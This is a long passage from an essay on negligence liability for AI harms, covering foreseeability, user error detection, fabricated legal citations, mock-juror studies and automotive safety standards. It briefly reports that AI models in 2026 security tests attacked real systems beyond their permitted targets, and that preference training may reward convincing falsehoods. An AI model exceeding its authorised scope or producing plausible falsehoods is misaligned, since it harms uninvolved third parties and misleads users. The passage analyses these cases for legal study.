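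The harms a system can cause depend on what it controls, so the loss of a single purpose matters less. Calo's car was built for driving, but its software also controlled an engine that produced poisonous gas. Exhaust had killed people in closed garages long before cars had software, so an engineer who let the software start the engine unattended had reason to think about where the car would be. Abungu imagines an agent managing a house's devices that turns on the electric stove at night and sets fire to something nearby. Fire is an obvious danger of a stove, even though the agent's decision to turn it on is bizarre.

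General-purpose agents change who can foresee the harm. Someone who connects an agent to a stove knows that it could start a fire. The company that built the underlying model may not know that the stove exists. It can foresee that some customers will connect the agent to dangerous equipment, but that knowledge is much vaguer. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view is that developers of general-purpose models will usually not be liable for unforeseeable uses, which leaves open how specific a developer's knowledge must be for a use to count as foreseeable.

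The possible victims of an agent with internet access are also harder to identify. A diagnostic program can harm a hospital's patients, but an agent can affect people who have no connection with its developer or user.

### Before and after the first disclosure

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models had entered real computer systems during security tests. The models were supposed to attack only targets set up for the tests.

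The harm would not have been unforeseeable just because a developer had never heard of such a case before the first disclosure. The testers had asked the models to break into computers, so unauthorised entry was what they were trying to produce. The risk of reaching the wrong computers was familiar too. Security testers routinely agree in advance which systems they may attack, and in 1988 a graduate student's experimental program spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. The testers might have been surprised that a model would carry on against a target that a competent human tester would have recognised as somebody's real system, but under Hughes that surprise concerns only the manner of harm.

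The disclosure matters more to breach. In Roe v Minister of Health (1954), two patients were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics at an English hospital in 1947. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, and the judge found that disinfectant had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Nobody knew at the time that this could happen, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the claims. Lord Justice Denning said the court must not look at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital that ignored the danger now that it was known could expect a court to find it negligent.

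AI developers are in a similar position after the first disclosure. Each must now assume that a model may leave a security test, which strengthens the case for checking the network boundary. The developer that had the first incident was in that position as soon as its staff discovered the intrusion. Unlike the invisible cracks in Roe, the risk of a badly isolated test network was already known, so even the first developer might struggle to show that it had taken enough care.

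It is less clear how far the lesson extends. If an AI office assistant deleted someone's files, the claimant might argue that the disclosures warned everyone that agents ignore boundaries. The developer would reply that the disclosures concerned models with hacking tools and instructions to attack. Jurors may prefer the claimant's broader reading. Monroy suggests in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that they may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

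Even a foreseeable intrusion may not lead to a successful claim, because the victim's loss may be purely financial.

### Abungu's argument from developers' choices

Abungu's first premise is that developers choose the unpredictability of AI, which many writers treat as a natural fact that makes it unfair to blame developers. Engineers define a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, and leave everything else out. The definition of a coffee machine, for example, covers water, beans and coffee but not where the beans come from. Abungu calls decisions about what to leave out "abstraction choices", building on work by Selbst and two co-authors. A developer who uses a large neural network instead of a set of readable rules has chosen not to specify how the system reaches its answers. One who trains the system by rewarding good results has chosen not to specify what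 it should do in every situation.

The next premise is that developers make these choices for their own purposes, mainly accuracy, efficiency and commercial success. Abungu then argues that people should not escape liability because of an obstacle they created. American courts already apply this idea to some problems of proof. In a 1970 California case that Abungu cites, a father and son drowned in a motel pool, and no witness could say how they died. The law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or put up a warning sign, and it had done neither. The court made the motel prove that this failure had not caused the deaths.

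Finally, Abungu argues that tort law gives bodily safety more weight than money, and concludes that judges should recognise a duty whenever the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent causes personal injury. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. The requirements of breach and proximate cause would not change.

Abungu's main example is a hospital AI agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgical list, and the patient dies. In a state that examines duty closely, such as New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular scheduling error, and the judge might end the case before a jury heard it. Under Abungu's rule, the family would get past that stage but would still have to prove that the developer had been careless.

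The premise about choice is the weakest part. Abungu accepts that more transparent designs would often be less accurate, and says elsewhere that the choices that make agents opaque are inseparable from their benefits. If so, the real choice was whether to build the agent at all. That may be a reason to make developers pay for the harm their agents do, but it supports strict liability as much as a change to negligence. Abungu answers that developers could make agents more predictable by making these choices more thoughtfully, which is plausible but would need evidence about particular designs.

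The conclusion can hold without that premise. A developer that releases an agent to schedule operations knows that it will sometimes make mistakes and that patients may suffer. This knowledge seems enough for a duty, whether or not the developer could have built a more transparent agent.

Choi says American defendants seldom contest duty, which suggests that the reform would change few cases. Abungu thinks claims face their greatest obstacles at the duty stage, but relies on authorities about negligence in general, not AI. The reform would not help victims of the security-test intrusions unless someone suffered physical or psychological injury.

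Gabriel Weil, whose work Abungu discusses, would change the test for proximate cause so that courts hold a developer responsible if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Maarten Herbosch would likewise allow liability when a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and thinks negligence should be adjusted rather than replaced. Both positions are close to the House of Lords' decision in Hughes. Weil's proposal also deals with juries that accept the duty but decide that the chain of events was too strange for liability, which Abungu's does not.

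### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Rane argues that training makes people even more likely to expect an AI to reason as they do. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. Raters reject obvious falsehoods, but convincing ones can get through, so the process may reward the errors that users are least likely to notice. Developers could foresee the harm by studying a model's behaviour before release, but Rane argues that they have little incentive to investigate thoroughly or to publish what they find. The people exposed to the harm therefore cannot foresee it.

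Negligence law already reduces the advantage of not looking for errors, because liability depends on what a reasonable developer would have known, so a company cannot defend itself by saying that it ran no tests. But the claimant has to show what proper tests would have found, usually without access to the system. Thorough testing also leaves records that a claimant's lawyer can use.

Rane would have courts start by presuming that AI behaviour differs from human behaviour and is less predictable, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of the model's behaviour, having independent testers try it on realistic uses, letting outsiders check the data and code, and reviewing any new use.

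Rane gives the example of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Rane asks whether the company could claim that it had no reason to know how its car would behave towards jaywalkers, or towards red-headed jaywalkers, if the training data included none. Neither detail affects whether the type of harm was foreseeable, since a pedestrian's death is a foreseeable result of driving. The details matter a great deal for breach, though, because any competent developer would test for jaywalkers but might have no reason to test for hair colour.

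The presumption that AI is unpredictable seems reasonable where the developer holds the relevant evidence. The presumption against using AI in dangerous work is harder to defend, because it would apply to a medical program or a self-driving car even if people did the same job less safely. Rane's draft also overstates how secretive developers are. It claims that the makers of the main closed models publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong, but the largest developers do publish such tests, and some of the security-test incidents became public because developers reported them.

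### Hindsight, unlimited liability and empty forecasts

Broad descriptions make it easier for hindsight to influence a verdict. Once a strange accident has happened, anyone can find a category that includes it and say that the category was always foreseeable. American courts tell juries to consider what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, but jurors may find this difficult. Rane cites research in which people judged an outcome more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child. A court can limit the influence of hindsight by first requiring the claimant to identify the missing precaution, then asking whether the developer had reason to take it before the accident. Documents from the time, including test results and complaints, are better evidence than an expert's later view that the failure was obvious.

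Another worry is that developers would be liable for everything their systems do if harm only had to be foreseeable in general. The law professors Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu quotes, object that liability for unforeseeable injuries will not lead anyone to take more precautions, because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that the rule would affect only duty, that defendants could still show reasonable care, and that some general precautions, such as choosing a more transparent model, do not require predicting a particular error. This reply works as long as juries properly apply the elements that come after duty. If they treated every harmful error as proof of carelessness, negligence would become strict liability in practice. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable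 care cannot remove the risk that AI agents will harm third parties.

The strongest objection is that predicting "anything can happen" does not help anyone decide what to do. Rane wants courts to regard AI behaviour as "foreseeably unforeseeable", and Selbst noted that a system known to be capable of anything might paradoxically make more harms foreseeable. But a prediction that rules nothing out gives no value for P in Hand's formula and does not favour one precaution over another. Selbst also pointed out the opposite difficulty, that nobody can give an example of an unforeseeable risk in advance, because naming it means foreseeing it. A carmaker that gave its software control of the engine today would struggle to claim that nobody had imagined Calo's accident, since he published it in 2018.

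A forecast is useful when it identifies what the system can affect. If a hospital knows that its scheduling agent can move a heart patient down the list without a doctor's approval, it can work out who could die and where to put a check, even if nobody can explain why the agent would do it. Being told only that the agent may behave unexpectedly does not help the hospital protect anyone.

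## When the user could not have noticed the error

A doctor may know that a diagnostic program is sometimes wrong and still have no way of telling that it is wrong about the patient in the room. Selbst considers this a bigger obstacle to claims against users than any of the three senses of foreseeability. The law normally expects people to know their tools well enough to use them safely. With some AI tools, Selbst argues, no amount of skill or attention would let a user tell good answers from bad ones. The argument runs as follows:

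1. Taking care means acting on what one can detect. A user breaches the standard of care only if greater care, of a kind people are capable of, would have prevented the harm.
2. Users cannot detect some AI errors at the moment they have to act.
3. The decision to use the tool was reasonable, for example because it makes fewer mistakes overall than people do.
4. So when one of these errors injures someone, the user is either never liable or strictly liable.

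Selbst doubts that courts would choose strict liability, which leaves the injured person with no claim against the user.

### What care a user could take

Negligence law sometimes requires more than a particular defendant could have done. It holds learner drivers to a standard they cannot meet, and it imposes liability for momentary lapses, although everyone has them. Tort theorists call these rules "pockets of strict liability", and Selbst accepts that they exist. But they require what most competent people manage most of the time. A duty to spot an error that nobody could spot would go much further, so the premise about care still holds for such errors.

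A user who cannot detect an error can sometimes still prevent harm. A doctor who cannot tell whether a recommended dose is right can ask a colleague, order another test or watch the patient more closely. Doing this for every recommendation would remove much of the reason for having the tool, but the extra work may well be worth it for a drastic, irreversible treatment.

How often users miss errors depends on what the tool is for. Some systems reproduce an ability people already have, such as recognising a bus, and anyone watching can see when they fail. Others look for patterns that people cannot find, so their users have no answer of their own to compare with the output. Selbst says that if a program diagnoses a rare disease the doctor had not considered, the doctor can only choose whether to believe it, almost as an article of faith.

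The user may discover the error too late or never. A wrong diagnosis usually becomes clear in time, but often through the injury it causes. With a personalised treatment, even a bad result is little proof of a mistake, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on a different treatment. Selbst's most extreme example is a security program that learns what normal traffic on a network looks like. If an intruder was already inside the network during training, the program treats the intrusion as normal, and the staff have no independent definition of "normal" to correct it with.

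Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies Hand's formula to this problem. If a program finds tumours from combinations of pixels that human eyes cannot perceive, the burden of checking it, B, is effectively infinite. B then exceeds P × L, so a doctor who does not check is not in breach. Htin suggests that an infinite burden may make the formula useless, but the formula still gives a clear answer.

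But a competent person can often recognise non-human errors, given the same evidence and enough time. Users may also get better at recognising them. Selbst cites a study by Mark Sendak and colleagues of a program used at Duke University's hospitals to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Staff developed new intuitions about the program as they worked with it. A court could eventually expect any careful user to have such knowledge, although a software update might make some of it obsolete.

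### The asthma model

The model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death comes from a 2015 study by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues. These patients died less often because they received intensive treatment and also, Selbst suggests, because they pay close attention to their breathing and so report symptoms sooner. A hospital that relied on the prediction to treat them less urgently would have taken away the care that had kept them alive.

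The researchers noticed the pattern because they had built the model to be interpretable, so a person could see how a patient's characteristics affected the prediction. Suppose a doctor using the model sees a low risk score and sees that asthma helped lower it. Because the doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, Selbst concludes that failing to overrule the model could be malpractice.

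Now suppose the model had linked pneumonia risk to skin cancer. The doctor could read the explanation just as easily but would have no medical reason to accept or reject it, and so would be no better able to spot an error than with an opaque model. Interpretability therefore restores the user's duty to overrule the model only when the explanation conflicts with something the user ought to know.

Selbst says nobody could have questioned the asthma prediction if the model had been opaque, which seems too strong. The doctor would still have seen asthma in the patient's file, and a low score for such a patient should have led the doctor to check again. But the doctor would not have known whether the score reflected a mistake about asthma or some reassuring detail elsewhere in the file.

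In the skin cancer example, a hospital that examines the model before anyone uses it can investigate an unfamiliar correlation by checking whether past patients with skin cancer received different treatment. A doctor cannot do that research while treating a patient. Interpretability may therefore help the people who choose and test a tool more than those who have to act on its output within minutes.

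### Invented citations

A lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a court decision exists, without knowing how a chatbot works. In Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions, with quotations, that ChatGPT had made up. No competent lawyer would invent decisions by mistake, but anyone who had tried to read these six would have found that they did not exist.

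Judge Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers in 2023. The rule he applied requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry and certify that their filings rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" He punished the lawyers less for using ChatGPT than for standing by the fake cases after the court questioned those cases, which he found to be bad faith.

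Lawyers in the early cases often said they had not known that AI could invent decisions. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that this excuse has lost most of its force because bar associations now tell lawyers to understand the technology's limits. Even before chatbots existed, lawyers had to read the cases they cited, so the excuse was never strong. That duty applies however strange the error was and however it arose. Courts do not impose sanctions automatically, though. In United States v. Cohen, the court declined to impose them because it did not find bad faith.

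These decisions concern professional discipline, not compensation. A client who sued the lawyer for negligence would also have to prove that the invented cases caused a loss, such as the dismissal of a good claim.

The researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings worldwide by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Most of the recorded cases involve people representing themselves. In the United Kingdom,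 *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October.

Checking a sample of the citations is not enough. Restrepo and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model of one part of a language model, the mechanism that weighs earlier words when choosing the next. In their worked example, the output was accurate at first and then switched to fabrication, so a lawyer who checked only the opening paragraphs would have missed it. They chose the numbers in the example, so it illustrates how this could happen but is weak evidence about commercial systems. Buying a specialist product does not remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools designed to retrieve real documents before answering.

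Other mistakes take longer to find. Hicks notes that AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client. A lawyer may have to repeat the research to find out whether a program has overlooked a better argument. The lawyer can do this, unlike a doctor faced with an invisible pattern of pixels, but a court would have to decide how much repetition is reasonable when the tool was meant to save that work.

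### The limits of supervision

Sometimes a user misses an error they would have recognised at once if they had been paying attention. The Phoenix taxis had no safety drivers, but a safety driver watching the road would have seen the pickup. However, people are bad at keeping watch when they have nothing to do.

Engineers call one version of this the handoff problem. Some partly automated cars monitor the road and alert the driver to take over in situations they cannot handle. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 150 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to look up, understand what is happening and act. Selbst reports that some manufacturers planned to skip this level of automation because people are so bad at taking over.

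People also tend to trust machines more than the evidence justifies. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which participants followed a guide robot during a simulated fire instead of leaving by a clearly marked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. Training and experience do not necessarily prevent this. Before Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed in 2021, its automatic throttle malfunctioned, and by Htin's account the pilots did not properly monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

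Too many warnings can be as bad as too few. Hospital software that warns of dangerous drug combinations often flags trivial risks, so doctors start to ignore it or switch it off. Michael Greenberg and Susan Ridgely, whom Selbst quotes, call this "alert fatigue". They point out that the software keeps a record of every ignored warning. A patient's lawyer can later pick out the one that mattered, even though the doctor saw it among many trivial ones.

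Selbst offers two ways to apply the reasonable person standard here. A court could demand whatever attention the task requires, so that anyone who cannot stay alert in a partly automated car should not drive one. Or it could accept that the reasonable person need not do what psychologists find the average person cannot do. The stricter approach would discourage people from using the technology, and the lenient one would leave more injured people without compensation.

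Precedent mostly supports the stricter reading, at least on the roads, where judges have long expected more care than most drivers take. American courts traditionally required railways and other carriers to take the highest practicable degree of care for their passengers, but even that rule did not demand every conceivable precaution. Ordinary motorists can also meet the usual standard on most journeys, whereas nearly everyone may fail to stay alert through hours of uneventful watching.

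The stricter reading can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision. One of her examples is the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the driver had been streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

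Htin treats the streaming as a natural result of passive monitoring, which is too generous. A driver can decide not to watch television, so a court can fairly call watching it careless. This need not excuse the company. In Benavides v. Tesla, the jury divided the fault between an inattentive driver and the carmaker. Someone who was trying to watch the road and drifted off after several quiet hours has a much better defence. In that case the employer had more control over the danger, since it could have shortened the shifts or put a second person in the car.

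### How mock jurors judge doctors

If jurors reasoned as Selbst does, they would excuse a doctor who followed advice that no doctor could have known was wrong. Experiments suggest that following the advice helps the doctor, though it does not guarantee a favourable verdict.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of American adults about a patient with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses.

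Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, where American courts use lay juries. The average ratings were:

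| AI recommendation and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept a recommendation of standard care than to reject it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, refusing it and giving standard care made a doctor seem little or no more reasonable. These results count against lawyers' prediction that malpractice law would deter doctors from following unorthodox AI advice. However, Tacconelli and colleagues used a generous margin, treating two averages as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation.

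Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting a standard recommendation fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the two teams also recruited through different survey companies, so the comparison is not exact.

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes a study led by Brown's Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had overlooked a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI. That fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants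 what share of the AI's "normal" results were mistaken reduced support for the patient from a half to a third.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who disagreed with an AI system that had correctly flagged a brain bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% when the radiologist had first read the scan without the AI and then again with it. The missed bleed and the injury were the same in both versions, so participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for independent judgment.

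The radiology cases do not directly test Selbst's argument, because a careful radiologist might have seen the bleed. The case of the unusual chemotherapy dose comes closer to testing it, and participants tended to think that accepting that advice was reasonable. The dose was five times the standard one, but laypeople could not know whether a doctor would find that absurd. None of the experiments asked about advice that any competent doctor would have recognised as nonsense. Unlike jurors in a real American trial, participants also did not hear opposing experts or deliberate.

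Participants in the chemotherapy experiments answered questions only about the doctor, so they could not blame anyone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), participants first consider whether the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system are at fault. They then learn that the AI is not a legal person and divide the fault among the other three, which can show whether they shift blame from the AI to the user.

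### The choice to adopt the tool

If no user could have caught the error, the claimant can ask whether anyone should have been using the tool. Selbst agrees that reasonableness must then depend on the decision to use AI, and that undetectable errors might be a reason to avoid a tool even if it is safer overall. He sets this aside because someone has already chosen the tool by the time the user acts. That is a fair defence for a doctor whose hospital bought the system, but the patient can sue the hospital. A lawyer who subscribes to a chatbot both chooses the tool and uses it. A claimant can therefore use evidence to dispute that adopting the tool was reasonable.

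A careful adopter would first check the tool's record on cases like the adopter's own, including easy ones that any competent person would get right. Overall accuracy is not enough. The asthma model's prediction was correct for the hospital's past patients, but staff could have endangered patients by acting on it. So a hospital should also ask what decisions staff will base on the output, and whether those decisions would change the conditions that made the predictions accurate.

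The adopter would then test whether its staff can catch the remaining errors. It would run realistic trials with some wrong answers planted among the right ones, and measure how many of the wrong answers they notice and how long checking takes. Htin argues that deployers should choose systems that show when a case is unlike the training data and which information influenced the result. As the skin cancer example shows, such displays help only people who can interpret them. If staff cannot catch an error, the hospital needs another safeguard, such as a second test before an irreversible treatment.

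Htin recommends requiring people to record their own view before they see the machine's. Judges, for example, would write down their reasons before seeing a risk score. The 2026 radiology experiment suggests that this would also help a doctor in court, although it did not measure whether doctors who work this way make fewer mistakes. Htin would also have staff practise responding to failures, much as American rail regulations require training on the limits of automated train control. An adopter should count the warnings the software produces on an ordinary day, since a doctor who receives hundreds will not read them all.

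Refusing to use a good tool could also be careless. *Law and Tech Collide* (2021) raises the question of whether driving without assistance systems is still reasonable if those systems make driving safer. A hospital that rejects a program more accurate than its doctors may face the same question from a patient whose cancer the program would have found. The fair comparison is between the program and the care patients would otherwise receive, including the human errors in that care.

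Examining the adopter's choice answers one of Selbst's worries, that professionals could escape their duty of care by buying a more sophisticated computer. But if a hospital has made all these checks and the program saves many more patients than it harms, a patient injured by an undetectable error will probably lose against both the doctor and the hospital, and would have to seek compensation from the company that built the program. Negligence law has always accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault, but Selbst fears that with AI such accidents will become normal.

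## What care developers and deployers can take against failures they cannot list

Safety engineers take precautions against failures they cannot describe. They treat these failures as a group, estimate how often one will happen, and try to make them rarer and less harmful. These precautions are relevant when a company is sued over an error that no user could have caught, because the company will probably answer that it could not test for a failure nobody had imagined. The most detailed methods come from the car industry.

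### Searching for unknown failures

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, or when people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. A check for faults can miss such hazards. Nothing seems to have broken in the Phoenix taxis, for example. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a vision component that needs no special precautions against faults but can still fail to recognise an object while all its hardware is working.

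ISO 21448 classifies driving situations, or scenarios, by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Low sun that blinds a camera might be known and unsafe until engineers add a second sensor. A car also gets through many scenarios that nobody planned for, and these are unknown but safe. Engineers worry most about scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe. The towed pickup in Phoenix was apparently one of these until the collisions.

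Engineers begin by specifying what the system should do and where, and then look for ways it could hurt someone. If they cannot remove a risk completely, they set a limit on how much may remain. They test the unsafe scenarios they know about and change the design until the system handles them safely. Then they search for unknown ones, for example by driving long distances on ordinary roads or by combining weather, traffic and road layouts in a simulator, and they fix and test any they find in the same way. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, the developer must finally estimate the remaining risk from unknown scenarios, show that it is within the limit, and keep checking the estimate after release.

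Developers can roughly gauge the risk from scenarios nobody knows about by counting how often new ones appear in testing. Suppose test cars meet ten dangerous surprises in a million kilometres. The engineers fix all ten and drive another million kilometres, in which only two new ones appear. They still cannot describe the next surprise, but they have some evidence that surprises have become rarer. That evidence applies only to similar roads and traffic, and it weakens whenever the software changes.

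Engineers cannot work out what to build from the failure rate alone. The Verge quotes Wendy Ju, an expert in human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, who says it is hard to know what to design around without some understanding of everything that might happen. A developer that cannot design a specific fix may still be able to slow the system down, restrict its use or delay its release.

### Limits on where the system operates

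Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system may operate. For a car, these might include certain roads, speeds and weather. Keeping a car out of fog prevents it from failing there, whatever the cause would have been.

*When and How Severely* (2026) used measured failures to set such limits for a driving model with noisy sensor data. A single limit on noise was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios tested. Average error was also an incomplete guide, because two disturbances could push the car equally far off its path on average while one caused severe failures more often.

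Operating limits work against failures linked to a condition that someone can name. The Phoenix tow truck was on an ordinary city road, and no sensible limit would have kept the taxis away from it. Limits are more useful once a failure is known. In 2026 Waymo found that on faster roads its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water. It had no permanent fix yet, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, every affected car had the changes by 20 April. When Waymo found that its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software.

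### Safety cases and the specification for AI

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a safety case for the Phoenix taxis, the developer might have claimed that the cars predict other vehicles' paths well enough to avoid them. A reviewer could then have asked whether the supporting tests included vehicles being towed. The standard also lists many unusual conditions for developers to consider.

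UL 4600 leaves most of the method to the developer. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a developer who claims the car perceives its surroundings well enough must report how often it misses real objects and how often it detects objects that are not there, but can choose what other evidence to offer. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the developer also decides what "safe" means. A safety case can therefore be complete by the developer's own criteria and still rest on a false assumption.

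In court, a safety case would be most useful as a record of what the developer knew and assumed before the accident. *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) argues that design choices contain hidden claims about what was knowable, and a safety case puts some of these claims in writing.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the AI in road vehicles. Developers use it with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and shift much of their attention from the code to the training data and tools. According to *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), the specification emphasizes continuous monitoring and inputs unlike the training data. Developers can address both with a separate program that monitors the AI and moves the car to a safe state when something looks wrong. Such a monitor can catch failures nobody listed if the input or the AI's behaviour looks unusual. It might not have helped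 in Phoenix, where the tow truck and the pickup were familiar objects in an odd arrangement.

The specification also assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI, such as a maximum error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers a further problem, that a slow response from a language model could delay a vehicle's steering, and finds the existing solutions under ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.

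### Staged release, monitoring and recall

A developer can release an update to a few cars or customers first and expand if nothing goes wrong, so that fewer people are exposed if something does. But a small trial often misses rare failures. If a failure happens once in 100,000 tasks on average, a trial of 50,000 tasks has only about a 39% chance of producing at least one.

Monitoring continues the search for failures after release, when the system is used in far more situations than any test covers. It works only if a person or program recognises the failures. A collision triggers an alarm, but a wrongly low risk score for a patient with asthma may look like any other score.

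In a recall, an American vehicle manufacturer reports a safety defect to the regulator and provides a remedy. A company that owns the cars and can update them remotely may have installed the remedy before it files the report. The filing is good evidence of what the company knew and when, but it does not prove that the remedy works.

### Hand's formula without a named failure

Hand's formula can be applied to a group of failures just as it is to a single one. Suppose a company's AI system performs 1,000,000 tasks a year and makes an average of one serious error per 100,000 tasks. Each error is different and unforeseen, and each costs someone $100,000. The company could halve the number of errors by running broader tests, which would cost $200,000 a year.

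Expected loss without the tests: 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × $100,000 = $1,000,000

Expected loss with the tests: $500,000

Loss avoided: $500,000

Burden of the tests, B: $200,000

The tests cost less than the loss they prevent, so omitting them would be unreasonable, even though nobody could have described any of the ten errors in advance. The company would not rebut the claim that it tested too little by saying that this particular error was unimaginable.

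The claimant still has to prove causation. The omitted tests would have prevented five of the ten errors, so, without further evidence, there is a 50% chance that they would have prevented the one that injured this claimant. The civil standard of proof requires more than 50%. All ten victims could therefore lose, although the company's carelessness caused five of the injuries. A victim would have a stronger case with evidence that the omitted tests were good at finding the kind of error that injured them.

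### When nobody knows the rate

A company seldom knows its error rate so exactly, but it can calculate how high the rate would have to be for the tests to be worthwhile. Because the tests prevent half of the errors, they save $50,000 for every error that would occur without them. They therefore pay for themselves if there would otherwise be more than four errors a year, or more than one in 250,000 tasks.

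Trial runs can show whether the true rate is likely to be lower than that. If a system completes *n* representative tasks without a serious error, its error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time.

After 100,000 tasks without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, there would be 30 errors a year, and the tests would save $1.5 million. The company would need 750,000 tasks without an error to rule out a rate above the break-even point. If the true rate were one in 100,000, as in the original example, a trial of 100,000 tasks would still produce no errors about 37% of the time. So a pilot with no errors can leave the case for more testing as strong as before.

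These figures assume that the trial tasks resemble the real ones, that one error does not make another more likely, and that someone notices every error. Copies of the same software can fail together, which would break the second assumption. The benefit of testing may also be uncertain. At the original error rate, the tests would have to prevent at least a fifth of the errors to justify their cost.

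If a company does not know how often its system makes errors or what testing would achieve, reasonable care may require it to find out. It could check a random sample of outputs, read complaints and look at similar systems, which may cost much less than running the full set of tests. Failing to look would be no more of a defence than skipping the tests.

The calculation is easy to abuse. Anyone who imagines a big enough disaster can justify almost any precaution, because a huge L makes up for a tiny P. Courts should therefore ask for some evidence for each number, even if the evidence supports only a range.

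### Custom and professional judgment

A developer may also argue in its defence that it tested as much as its competitors did. Hand rejected a similar defence in 1932, in The T.J. Hooper. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off the American coast after missing the weather reports because they had no working radio receivers. Some tugs carried radios, but it was not the general custom. Hand found the owners liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

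Hurwitz and Lu describe custom as setting a minimum for what a defendant should know without limiting what the law can demand. If one developer tests each release against unusual traffic, a claimant can use that to show that such testing is practical. A court can also decide that all developers should do this testing even if none currently does.

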